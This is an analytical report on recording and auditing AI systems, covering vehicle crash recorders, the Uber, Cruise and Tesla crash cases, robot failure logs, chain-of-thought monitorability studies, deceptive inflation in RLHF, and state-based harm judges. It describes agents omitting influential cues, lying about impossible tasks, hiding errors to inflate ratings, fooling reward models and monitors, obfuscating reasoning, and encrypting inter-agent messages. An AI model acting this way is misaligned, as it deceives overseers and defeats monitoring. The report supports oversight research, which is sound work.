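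The requirement to store 20 seconds of data instead of five would have applied from September 2027. Suppliers argued that it could require new circuit boards and even new crash tests, while Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that it needed only minimal software changes and a little more memory. In May 2026, NHTSA kept the requirement but delayed it. A quarter of each large manufacturer's cars must comply from September 2028 and all of them from September 2031, so the legal minimum is still five seconds. Even 20 seconds of speed and braking data won't show what a camera or driver-assistance system perceived.

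A 2020 UN regulation on automated lane keeping specifies a recorder designed to show whether the person or the system was driving. It logs events such as the system's activation, its requests for the driver to take over and its emergency manoeuvres. This log can show who was in control at the time of a crash, but not whether the system had detected the obstacle.

The newer version of the recorder comes closer to recording what the vehicle perceived. A UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Vehicles must carry a recorder that makes safety-relevant data available for oversight (UN News, 2026). In April, the working group had agreed that the draft would require images from seven seconds before a triggering event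 to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Negotiators amended the recording specifications again before adoption, so the final details may differ. Governments have six months to object to a new UN vehicle regulation, so this one could not have been in force by early December.

Regulators also negotiated over how to record detected objects. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) lists changes that the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK proposed in February. An image can show that a person was in view, but a reviewer also needs the object list to tell whether the software missed the person or detected them and then planned badly. Storage is again the main objection. CLEPA, the European association of car suppliers, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that requirements to keep non-essential data would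 raise cloud storage costs.

*The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, proposed equipping robots with the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record sensor data and relevant internal states so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident. In 2022, Winfield, Jirotka and two colleagues published a draft open standard, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. It covers sensor data, actuator data (what the motors did) and control decisions, and is meant for investigating near misses as well as accidents.

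This is the most informative of the three designs because it connects what the robot sensed to what it decided and did. But how much it shows about perception depends on the form in which the robot stores its sensor data. If the robot logs "face detected" and discards the camera image, an investigator can't check whether there was a face.

### Tempe, 2018: a log of changing classifications

Uber's test car struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was a development vehicle, so it recorded far more than a crash recorder would, and Uber gave the NTSB data from the whole trip. The data showed how the system had classified the pedestrian and what path it had predicted for her.

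| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (by lidar, as in all later rows) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
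| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the woman's earlier positions. It treated her as a newly detected object, and without a history it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software assumed she was travelling along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because it wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

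The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because of worries about false alarms. By the end of that second, the software could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

The car slowed from 44.8 mph to 40.5 mph between 3.9 and 0.2 seconds before impact because it was approaching a right turn. Investigators knew this because the system had logged its plans. From the speeds alone, the slowing would have looked like a mild reaction to the pedestrian. A log with only the last classification, "bicycle, in the car's path", would also have misled them, because it would have looked like a correct detection followed by a failure to brake. To interpret even the full sequence of classifications, investigators had to know what the software did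 with an object's history when it reclassified the object.

The video was a poor guide to what the system and a person could have perceived. The pedestrian appears in the forward-facing recordings only about two seconds before impact, although the radar had detected her more than three seconds earlier. NTSB investigators visited the site at the same hours over the following days and found that visibility was considerably better than in the recording. They concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, whereas someone with only the video might conclude that nobody could have reacted in time.

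Another camera showed that the operator was looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her phone was out of the camera's view, but her phone records showed that she had been streaming a television show. Uber could have reviewed its operators' behaviour on earlier trips, but the NTSB found that it rarely did.

Volvo also used the records to test whether its own emergency braking, which Uber's system disabled whenever it was driving, would have prevented the collision. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, based on the videos. The braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real results might have been worse.

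### San Francisco, 2023: what the video showed and what regulators saw

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), the taxi's system had detected a person but classified the collision as a side impact. The taxi therefore tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet.

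A log of the system's conclusions would describe a side collision and then a sensible move out of traffic. The video was much more informative. Cruise describes a 45-second, nine-pane recording that shows the taxi pulling forward after it had stopped. The company played or tried to play this recording when it briefed regulators the next day.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles disputed this. It claimed that the video Cruise played showed only part of the accident and left out the dragging, according to Luu's condensed version of an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The investigation found that transmission problems had "impeded or prevented regulators from seeing the pullover maneuver", as quoted in ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. Cruise's staff didn't mention the manoeuvre aloud either. The two accounts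 are compatible if Cruise started the full video and the regulators received only part of it.

Some regulators also got an incomplete account in words. Fortune reports that in early communications Cruise told them only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. That was true, but it left out that the car had started moving again. The department suspended Cruise's driverless licence on 24 October. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that Cruise did mention the dragging in a later report to NHTSA.

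Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors, reviewed more than 200,000 documents and found that the evidence didn't establish an intent to mislead. But its clients were Cruise and GM, and Smith points out that its report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions.

In this case, some of the worst harm came after the first impact. US crash recorders will have to keep an additional 15 seconds of data, all from before a crash, so the extra data wouldn't cover the dragging unless the dragging triggered a second recording.

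### Key Largo, 2019: a recording Tesla couldn't find

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. He dropped his phone, reached for it and ran through a T-junction at 62 mph. The car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla and asked for data on what Autopilot had perceived.

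*Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes how Tesla normally gets this data. After a crash, the car's computer packs the Autopilot data into a "snapshot" and sends it to Tesla. Tesla's system unpacks the files, distributes them across its servers and indexes them by computer and trip. Tesla can use the files to make an augmented video showing what the car's systems were detecting and commanding.

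Tesla searched its servers by both identifiers, found video from the forward-facing camera and a diagnostic log but no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In October 2024, the plaintiffs' experts recovered the snapshot from the car's computer, which the Florida Highway Patrol had kept, and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla then admitted that it had had the data all along.

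The copy in the car had been at risk for five years. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car marked its own copy for deletion, as it normally would, once Tesla's server confirmed that it had received the data. Switching on the car's computer could start automatic processes, such as software updates, that might overwrite the data. The plaintiffs' expert avoided this by working from a forensic copy.

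The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and trying to destroy it. Thadani and Siddiqui report testimony from a Tesla engineer that someone at the company had probably deleted the central copy. That testimony is hard to reconcile with the court's finding that Tesla still had the data. Judge Beth Bloom didn't find enough evidence that Tesla had acted wilfully. She called its failure to find the data negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the snapshot.

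The augmented video made from the snapshot showed the car detecting a vehicle from about 170 feet and a pedestrian from about 116 feet. At 62 mph, a car covers those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs also said that separate radar data would show the car had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet, nearly four seconds away.

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) treats it as undisputed that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, and that its emergency brakes never engaged. Speed and pedal data alone would have shown only that the driver pressed the accelerator and didn't brake.

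But the recovered data didn't explain everything. Autopilot shut down about 1.65 seconds before the crash, with a visual alert but no stated cause. The two sides disagreed about whether McGee had disabled the automatic braking by pressing the accelerator. Tesla's lawyer said the augmented video proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, while the plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed that the car had failed to warn him.

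Tesla also had data from before the crash showing that McGee's car had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months he owned it, but the company didn't significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. Uber likewise didn't act on the warning in its videos of its operator.

In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and held it liable for $243 million. Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

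A similar investigation might fail today. The hacker who recovered the snapshot told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and that he could no longer extract it.

### Robots whose models go straight from images to movements

The NTSB could trace the Tempe failure because Uber's software worked in readable stages of detection, classification, path prediction and planning. Many newer robots instead use a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and outputs movements. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, outputs seven numbers at each step. Six specify how to move and rotate the robot's hand, and the seventh specifies whether to open or close its gripper.

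Suppose the robot's hand closes beside the cup instead of around it. The logged numbers show where the hand went, but not whether the model mistook a shadow for the cup, misjudged the distance, or located the cup correctly but moved the hand badly. The draft standard for the ethical black box includes control decisions, but this kind of model may not produce any decision that a recorder could store in readable form.

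One alternative is to use the model's internal signals. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, trained a small detector on the internal features of vision-language-action models during successful and failed runs. The detector scores how likely the current run is to fail, and it also worked on tasks outside its training data. They tested it with OpenVLA and two other models, in simulation and on real robots. The score can trigger a stop or a request for help, but it doesn't show what went wrong. An investigator could apply the detector to an old run only if the log contained the internal features, or if they could rerun the same model on the exact inputs from that run.

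Video can reveal failures that a robot's movements don't. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) combined two monitors. One detected erratic behaviour by checking whether the robot's successive planned movements were consistent. The other, a vision-language model, checked video for lack of progress, which catches a robot that moves smoothly but does the wrong thing. Together they detected 18% more failures than either did alone. The robots used an earlier type of control model, so the figure may not carry over to vision-language-action models.

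*RoboFAC* (2025) trained a model on recordings of failed runs to explain failures from video and suggest corrections. The model outperformed GPT-4o by 34.1% on the project's own benchmark. When it supplied corrections to a robot during four real tasks, the average success rate rose by 29.1% in relative terms. This is some evidence that the explanations were useful, although a correction can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong. A slipping grip or too much force may be hard to see on video, so a log without force readings could leave such a failure unexplained.

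A text summary can combine data from several sensors in a form that a language model can use. In *REFLECT* (2023), Liu, Bahety and Song converted a robot's images, depth readings, sounds and internal state into a layered written summary, from individual observations up to the robot's subgoals. A language model then used the summary to locate the failure and explain it. Sound can reveal events that a camera might miss, such as an object falling behind a counter. But if the software that writes the summary doesn't recognise the noise, the language model has no evidence of the fall.

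## Whether the agent's own account fills the gap

When a harness doesn't keep an image or a sound, the agent's own words may still describe what mattered in it. Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and most send messages to users or other agents. Agents base this text on the model input, so it could reveal that a caller was slurring even if the pharmacy kept no audio. But its usefulness depends on whether agents write down what influenced them.

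### Patterns that agents used without mentioning

Rahman, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Task*, tested four multimodal agents in 360 simulated household episodes. In each episode, the agent controlled a robot with a camera and carried out 24 ordinary requests, such as finding keys or putting away a wallet. The requests never named the room that held the item, but the researchers planted a shortcut to it, such as an arrow on the floor. They also added belongings that revealed one of the owner's interests, and a growing hazard, such as a puddle spreading towards a power strip. Nobody told the agent about these patterns. Matching episodes used the same requests with the patterns switched off, so the arrow pointed to a random room and the puddle stayed the same size.

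The prompt asked the agent to describe what it was doing and why before every action, so it had many chances to mention the arrow. A judge model searched everything the agent wrote, including its reasoning, for a statement of each pattern. The table covers the standard episodes, 15 with patterns and 15 without for each agent. The gain is how much more often the agent entered the right room first when the shortcut worked.

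| Agent | Gain from the shortcut | Stated the shortcut | Claimed a pattern when there was none |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23 points | 7% of episodes | 27% of episodes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26 points | 67% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 points | 33% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 points | 13% | 60% |

GPT-6.1 Sol gained almost as much from the shortcut as Gemini 4 Argon but mentioned it in only one of 15 episodes. A reviewer who read everything it wrote would probably think it was good at searching. The omission matters more when the shortcut fails, as it did on four of the 24 requests. On those four, GPT-6.1 Sol went into the wrong room 59% of the time, compared with 34% by chance. Someone investigating those mistakes would usually find no mention of the arrow. None of the four agents told the owner about the shortcut in these episodes.

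The agents also rarely warned the owner about the hazard, giving one warning in 60 standard episodes in which it was growing. In separate chats, when shown three views of the hazard in time order and given no other task, every agent reported that it was growing, so they were able to recognise the danger. Forgetting doesn't fully explain the missing reports either. After the episodes, GPT-6.1 Sol recognised 84% of the patterns on a checklist, although it had put only 2% of them in a handoff note for a colleague. The checklist described each pattern, so the 84% may overstate what the model had worked out on its own.

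Rahman and colleagues found that adding one sentence asking the agent to report any pattern or anything unusual helped, but also produced more false reports. With that sentence, GPT-6.1 Sol stated the shortcut in 53% of episodes and told the owner about it in 47%. All four agents claimed more patterns that didn't exist, and for Claude Opus 5.5 the share of episodes with a false claim rose from 33% to 79%. A reviewer without the images couldn't tell the true reports from the false ones.

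The houses were synthetic, and each condition had few episodes. Some agents may also have followed the arrow because it was there, without learning that it predicted where the item was. Whether they had learned this matters little to a reviewer, because the arrow still affected where the robot went and doesn't appear in the log.

### What written reasoning adds

Reasoning can still be much better evidence than actions. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues tested this at OpenAI by giving a monitor only an agent's reasoning, only its "actions", or everything from the run. The "actions" here included tool calls, the tools' responses and the final answer. The researchers scored the monitor by multiplying the share of positive cases it caught by the share of negative cases it cleared, so random guessing would score 0.25.

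The monitor did much better with the agent's reasoning alone than with its actions alone, and best with everything. The actions-only version included tool outputs, so its log wasn't especially thin. Monitors generally did better when the agent's reasoning was longer. The tests covered sabotage and cheating on impossible coding tasks, as well as milder behavior, such as letting a user's opinion influence an answer. The agents were models such as GPT-5 and o3, which newer models have replaced.

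These results are compatible with the household study if reasoning mainly reveals what a model has to work out in words. An agent can follow an arrow without a plan, but it needs one to sabotage code while appearing to do its assigned task, and that plan is likely to appear in its reasoning.

One of OpenAI's tests fits this explanation. Guan and colleagues gave models tasks they couldn't complete, such as by removing the image from a question about a chart or making every tool call fail. A model counted as misbehaving if it lied about having done the task or didn't disclose that it couldn't. The monitor often missed this misbehavior, although it caught most misconduct in the other tests of this type. Guan and colleagues point out that the lie is simple, so the model probably doesn't need to reason about it.

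The harness could also have recorded that the model's input contained no image. That log entry would have exposed the lie without anyone having to read the agent's reasoning.

### Whether explanations name the visual evidence

A more direct test is to change an image, then check whether the model's answer changes and whether its explanation mentions the change to the image. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as what colour a polygon was, then added marks to the image that suggested a wrong answer. They used 50 scenes that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, had answered correctly without the marks. With the marks added, it chose the suggested answer in 44 scenes, and in 40 of those its explanation didn't mention the marks.

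When a written hint endorsed the same wrong answer as the marks, the model made 49 errors and mentioned at least one of the two influences in 43 of them. Its explanations seem more complete, but 35 named only the written hint and just eight mentioned the marks. A reviewer who had only the text would probably blame the hint and remove it, although the marks alone had caused nearly as many errors.

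Commercial models varied in whether they mentioned misleading cues. With both kinds of misleading cue, GPT-6 Luna switched to the endorsed answer on 19 of 22 visual comparison questions and never mentioned a cue. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite switched on 20 of 42 polygon questions and mentioned a cue every time. The tasks differed, so these figures don't show which model is more likely to mention a cue.

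Rahimiakbar and colleagues also tried asking models to state their visual evidence and acknowledge any cues. On 40 polygon scenes, this cut Qwen2.5-VL's unexplained errors from six to none, while its total errors stayed at 39. Having those explanations would still help a reviewer, who needs to know why an error occurred. But the improvement wasn't reliable. Across 12 combinations of model and task, unexplained errors became less common in four and more common in five.

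Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, used an image editor to remove single objects from pictures, which gave them about 5,300 before-and-after pairs. They measured how far the removal changed the model's probabilities for each possible answer:

shift = ½ Σ |p_k − q_k|,

where p_k and q_k are the probabilities of answer k before and after the edit. A shift of 0 means the probabilities stayed the same, and 1 means they changed completely. If explanations name the evidence that matters, they should mention the removed object more often when the shift is large.

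Explanations were only slightly more likely to mention the object when the shift was larger. For eight open models that explained their reasoning before answering, the average correlation between the shift and a mention of the object was 0.20 on one dataset and 0.13 on the other. It was higher, at 0.30 and 0.26, when the models answered first and explained afterwards. The models wrote these explanations in response to a prompt, with their built-in reasoning modes turned off where possible, so the figures may not apply to those modes.

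Noise may explain part of the weak correlation. When one model reasoned before answering, its average shift was 0.079 if the editor reproduced the picture without removing anything, compared with 0.138 if an object was missing. When the same model answered first, the shifts were 0.035 and 0.096. Changes unrelated to the object would lower the correlation even if the explanations were accurate, and they made up a larger share of the shift when the model reasoned first. It is therefore too early to conclude that explanations written after the answer are more trustworthy.

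Some newer models include pictures in their reasoning, such as a crop of the relevant part of an image, but these may not show the evidence behind an answer. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, found that altering the pictures barely changed the models' answers, while altering the written reasoning changed them significantly. Checking the answer doesn't validate the account either, because Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, found that reasoning can describe an image wrongly and still reach the right answer, or describe it correctly and reach a wrong one.

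### When the agent's notes replace the recording

Some agents are designed to work from their own notes after viewing an image or hearing a sound. *Native Active Perception as Reasoning for Omni-Modal Understanding* (Xing, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes OmniAgent, which answers questions about long videos. At each turn, the model requests some frames, a stretch of audio or a short clip. It then writes an observation about what it received, reasons about what is still missing and chooses its next action. The harness removes the media from the model's context and keeps the text.

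This keeps the computation needed to process an hour-long video manageable. On LVBench, a test of long-video understanding, OmniAgent scored 50.5%, while a general model ten times its size scored 47.3% and used far more frames. Developers therefore have good reason to copy the design.

If the harness logs only this context, the log is the agent's own account of what it saw and heard. Like a caption written by the agent's own model, it will probably repeat anything the agent misread or misheard.

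OmniAgent's training checked its notes only indirectly. Xing and colleagues selected example runs that reached the right answer, then had GPT-4o rate whether each step of reasoning followed from the notes. GPT-4o didn't compare the notes with the video, so an invented detail could pass if the reasoning was coherent and the answer was correct. The next stage of training rewarded only the final answer, so it wouldn't favour a note about someone falling over in the background, for example, unless the question depended on it.

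OmniAgent's log keeps each request for media, with its start and end times. A reviewer who still has the video can extract the same frames and compare them with the notes.

Reviewers outside the company that runs the model may not even get the agent's full account. Guan and colleagues left the Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 and 3 models out of their comparison because the interfaces provided only a summary of the reasoning. A customer investigating one of those models would have only a summary of how the model described an image. When Rahman and colleagues split the household tasks among several agents, GPT-6.1 Sol's harness encrypted the messages between them, so the researchers couldn't tell whether any of its robots had reported the hazard to the agent in charge.

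### What training on partial records rewards

Incomplete records can also affect how agents learn to behave. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), evaluators compare pairs of runs, software learns from their choices to score runs, and training makes the agent more likely to produce high-scoring ones. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when the evaluators see only part of each run.

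Let s be everything that happened in a run and G(s) its true value to the evaluator. The evaluator sees only O(s), for example a log file, and forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)), which is a probability for each run s′ that might have produced that log. To the evaluator, the run is worth the average value of those possibilities:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′), summed over all possible runs s′.

A policy is an agent's way of choosing actions. Its true performance, J, is the average of G over its runs, and its apparent performance, J_obs, is the average of G_obs. If the training software assumes that the evaluator saw everything, it will train the agent to maximise J_obs. The evaluator can be wrong about a run in two directions:

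overestimation error E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation error E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. Installing only the driver is worth 1. If the agent also tries to install CUDA, the total is 11 if it succeeds and −4 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages during the attempt. A failure then leaves the same log as stopping after the driver, but the total is −5 because the evaluator dislikes hidden errors. A success appears in the log whether or not the agent suppresses errors.

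Suppose the attempt has a 50% chance of success, and an evaluator who sees no mention of CUDA thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure. The evaluator then values a log that omits CUDA at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure. Hiding errors therefore has an apparent value of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, although its true value is only 3. The table compares this with a case in which success is unlikely and the evaluator is much more suspicious.

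| After installing the driver | J, 50% success, 50% suspicion | J_obs | J, 10% success, 90% suspicion | J_obs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent should try the installation and leave errors visible, but training rewards hiding them. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that a policy's average overestimation error and J_obs are both higher than the best policy's. Here the average overestimation rises from 0 to 1.5. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. With these payoffs, training would favour concealment unless the evaluator were more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure.

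In the second case, the agent should stop, because the attempt will probably fail. But the suspicious evaluator would take a silent log as a sign of a hidden failure, so training rewards the agent for attempting the task visibly anyway. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*. The resulting policy has a lower average underestimation error than the best policy, so the evaluator is better informed, but the agent performs worse. In this example, the underestimation error falls from 5.4 to 0, and the true value falls from 1 to −2.5.

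They prove that at least one of deceptive inflation and overjustification must occur whenever training on partial observations selects a policy that isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy isn't among those with the highest J_obs. J_obs − J equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so this difference must be larger for it. It must therefore have more overestimation than the best policy, which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which is overjustification, or both.

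The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the policy with the highest J_obs. It also assumes that the evaluator's chance of preferring one run to another is a fixed function of how much better that run looks. Real evaluators are less consistent. The evaluator also doesn't know the agent's policy. An evaluator who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly could correct for what the log omits, and J_obs would equal J.

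Lang and colleagues also leave out agents that report their own results, so the theorem doesn't directly cover a log made of the agent's notes. Such an agent would probably have more opportunity to make a run look good, because it writes the evidence itself.

The pharmacy agent shows how ordinary deceptive inflation could be. If evaluators read only transcripts, an agent that ignores slurred speech and places the order gets a good rating, while one that refuses the refill looks erratic. Training would then favour ignoring the slurring. The agent could avoid the low rating by telling the caller why it was refusing, which would put the reason in the transcript. Such explanations would be useful, but they would become overjustification if the agent spent so long explaining routine decisions that callers gave up before getting their medicine.

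### What modelling the evaluator can repair

Training software with an accurate model of the evaluator's beliefs could account for what the evaluator couldn't see. It would look for values of the runs that explain the evaluator's choices, given what was in each log. Lang and colleagues prove that this sometimes recovers the true value of every run, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. In other cases, several sets of values remain possible even with unlimited feedback.

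What remains is called the ambiguity, written ker B ∩ im Γ. The set im Γ contains the run values that could come from assigning a reward to each state, and ker B contains the changes in run values that, for every log, average to zero under the evaluator's belief. If a change belongs to both sets, adding it to the true values would not alter any of the evaluator's choices, so no amount of feedback could rule it out.

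The CUDA example has this problem. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so feedback gives only the average value of the two kinds of success. Software could wrongly infer that success with errors suppressed is extremely valuable, and train the agent to suppress them. In an experiment with the first case in the table, the corrected software still chose to hide errors. In the second case it correctly chose to stop, but Lang and colleagues attribute this to luck because the ambiguity remained.

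Their other example has no ambiguity. An agent installs the programming language Python and can then try to install NumPy, an add-on whose installer normally logs only errors. Silence can mean that NumPy installed successfully or that the agent never tried. When the evaluator thought silence meant success 90% of the time, ordinary training taught the agent to skip the installation and still get credit for it. When the evaluator thought so only 10% of the time, training taught the agent to produce a long, unwanted log. The corrected software chose the normal installation in both cases.

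The software in these experiments had an exact model of the simulated evaluator's beliefs. Real people's beliefs differ and are hard to measure. Lang and colleagues show that small mistakes in the model of those beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, but this guarantee applies only when there is no ambiguity. They suggest adding some evaluations based on full observations, which take more resources. A log of the agent's commands would also solve the CUDA problem, because it would show whether the agent had suppressed errors.

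Researchers have found some evidence of similar effects in real language models. Lang and colleagues cite Denison and colleagues (2024) and Wen and colleagues (2024) as detailed evidence that deceptive behaviour can emerge when evaluators have partial observations or limited time. Guan and colleagues report a few cases from OpenAI's training runs in which text in an agent's final answer, apparently written to fool a reward model, also fooled their monitors.

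Rating agents on their written reasoning could make that record less reliable too. In one run, Guan and colleagues rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its reasoning became much shorter, sometimes only a filler word such as "Weasel", and monitors did significantly worse. In a second run, they penalised only the mention of three specific topics, and monitoring got worse in just one of 13 evaluations, perhaps because those topics seldom came up in training. OpenAI doesn't directly reward or penalise the content of reasoning in its normal training. In the two large runs that Guan and colleagues examined, that training didn't make the reasoning much less useful to monitors.

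## Checking the log against the state of the world

An agent's log may omit what the agent perceived, but the agent's actions often leave changes that a reviewer can inspect directly. In Setia and colleagues' example of the emailed slide deck, the trajectory looks like routine internal mail, but a judge with access to the mail system could find the outside address in the group's membership list.

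Developers have mostly checked the state of the world to see whether an agent finished its task. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) describes a judge that lists the conditions a finished desktop task should meet, then checks them in files and settings that the screenshots may not show. Looking for harm is harder because it could be anywhere, whereas a task has an expected result to check for.

### Comparing the state before and after a run

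The simplest method is to copy the relevant records before and after the run and compare the copies. *Agent-Diff* (2026) does this for replicas of workplace services such as Slack and Google Calendar. A record found only in the later copy was inserted, one found only in the earlier copy was deleted, and one with the same identifier but different contents was updated. Without the earlier copy, a reviewer can't tell a deleted record from one that never existed.

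Comparing whole databases can also reveal changes that nobody thought to look for. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with a correct version in 507 business tasks, which exposes duplicate records and changes to unrelated records. A pharmacy can't make the same comparison because it has no correct version of its database.

In *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the application specifies in advance which changes it will accept. In the paper's example, it approves marking an invoice as paid, but a database rule automatically adds a notification. The call succeeds, and rereading the invoice would confirm the update but not reveal the notification. The paper's software holds both changes back, finds the notification and cancels both.

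If the software can't confirm that it has observed every relevant change, it marks the result as indeterminate. Reviewers of stored evidence need this category too, since finding no unexpected changes means little if the agent could also have written somewhere they didn't check. In a test with twelve business tasks, the software accepted every clean run and rejected all 39 combinations of task and planted fault, but someone first had to work out the approved result of each task.

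### One judge model with different evidence

Setia and colleagues tested how much the environment state helps a judge detect harm. They kept the judge model, the definition of harm and the reasoning setting the same, and varied the evidence. A trajectory judge received the record of what the agent did and said, and gave its verdict in a single response. A state judge didn't get that record but could use read-only tools to examine what the agent had worked on, and a combined judge had both the record and the tools.

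The tests used three sets of agent runs. The desktop set, from a benchmark called OS-Harm, has 150 recorded runs that people had labelled as harmful or harmless. There was no live machine to inspect, so "state" for this set meant recorded screens and files. The other two sets have 45 runs by an agent with access to a computer's files and 75 by an agent using a browser. In many of these runs the agent had harmful instructions, and separate checks of the resulting state established whether harm had occurred.

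The table covers the 127 harmful runs on which both the trajectory judge and the state judge gave a verdict, using versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Test set | Harmful runs | Caught by both | State judge only | Trajectory judge only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 61 | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Files | 44 | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Browser | 22 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 127 | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 |

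The trajectory judge caught 60% of the harms, the state judge 78%, and at least one of them 86%.

Most of the harms that only the state judge caught looked ordinary in the trajectory. In one browser run, the agent replaced the user's payment card, but the trajectory recorded only that it had saved a card. The trajectory judge caught only 5 of the 22 browser harms, possibly because a click, unlike most typed commands, doesn't show what it will do.

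Eight of the ten harms that only the trajectory judge caught were desktop runs in which the agent complied with a harmful instruction but changed nothing on the desktop. The combined judge caught two of the harms that both judges had missed on their own. One had not yet taken effect when the state judge ran, and the other was a deletion, which the state judge couldn't detect because it had no earlier copy to compare against.

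These totals depend heavily on how each test set defined harm. People labelled the desktop runs from the trajectories, and the trajectory judge did slightly better on those, with 67% against the state judge's 64%. In the other two sets, the labels came from the state, and the state judge did much better. Harm that left no lasting effect couldn't count in those sets. The split of 33 to 10 therefore doesn't show how often reviewers would need each kind of evidence in practice. The state judge also had many chances to investigate, while the trajectory judge had a single response, so the evidence may not explain the whole difference.

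### The price in false alarms

On the 86 harmless desktop runs, the trajectory judge raised 6 false alarms and the state judge raised 14. Flagging every run that either judge flagged would produce 15 false alarms. At that rate, the 9,900 harmless runs in the earlier example would produce about 1,700, compared with about 700 from the trajectory judge alone.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows why a judge's detection rate is hard to interpret without its false-alarm rate. In one test, a judge saw only a customer's request and the agent's final reply, so it could not detect four types of fault that left the reply unchanged. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, but it flagged clean runs just as often. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the flag rate on clean runs from the flag rate on faulty ones.

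A similar subtraction for the desktop set gives 60 percentage points both for the trajectory judge alone (67% minus 7%) and for the two judges together (77% minus 17%). With the state judge added, the monitoring caught six more harms and raised nine more false alarms, so it became stricter but no better at telling harmful runs from harmless ones.

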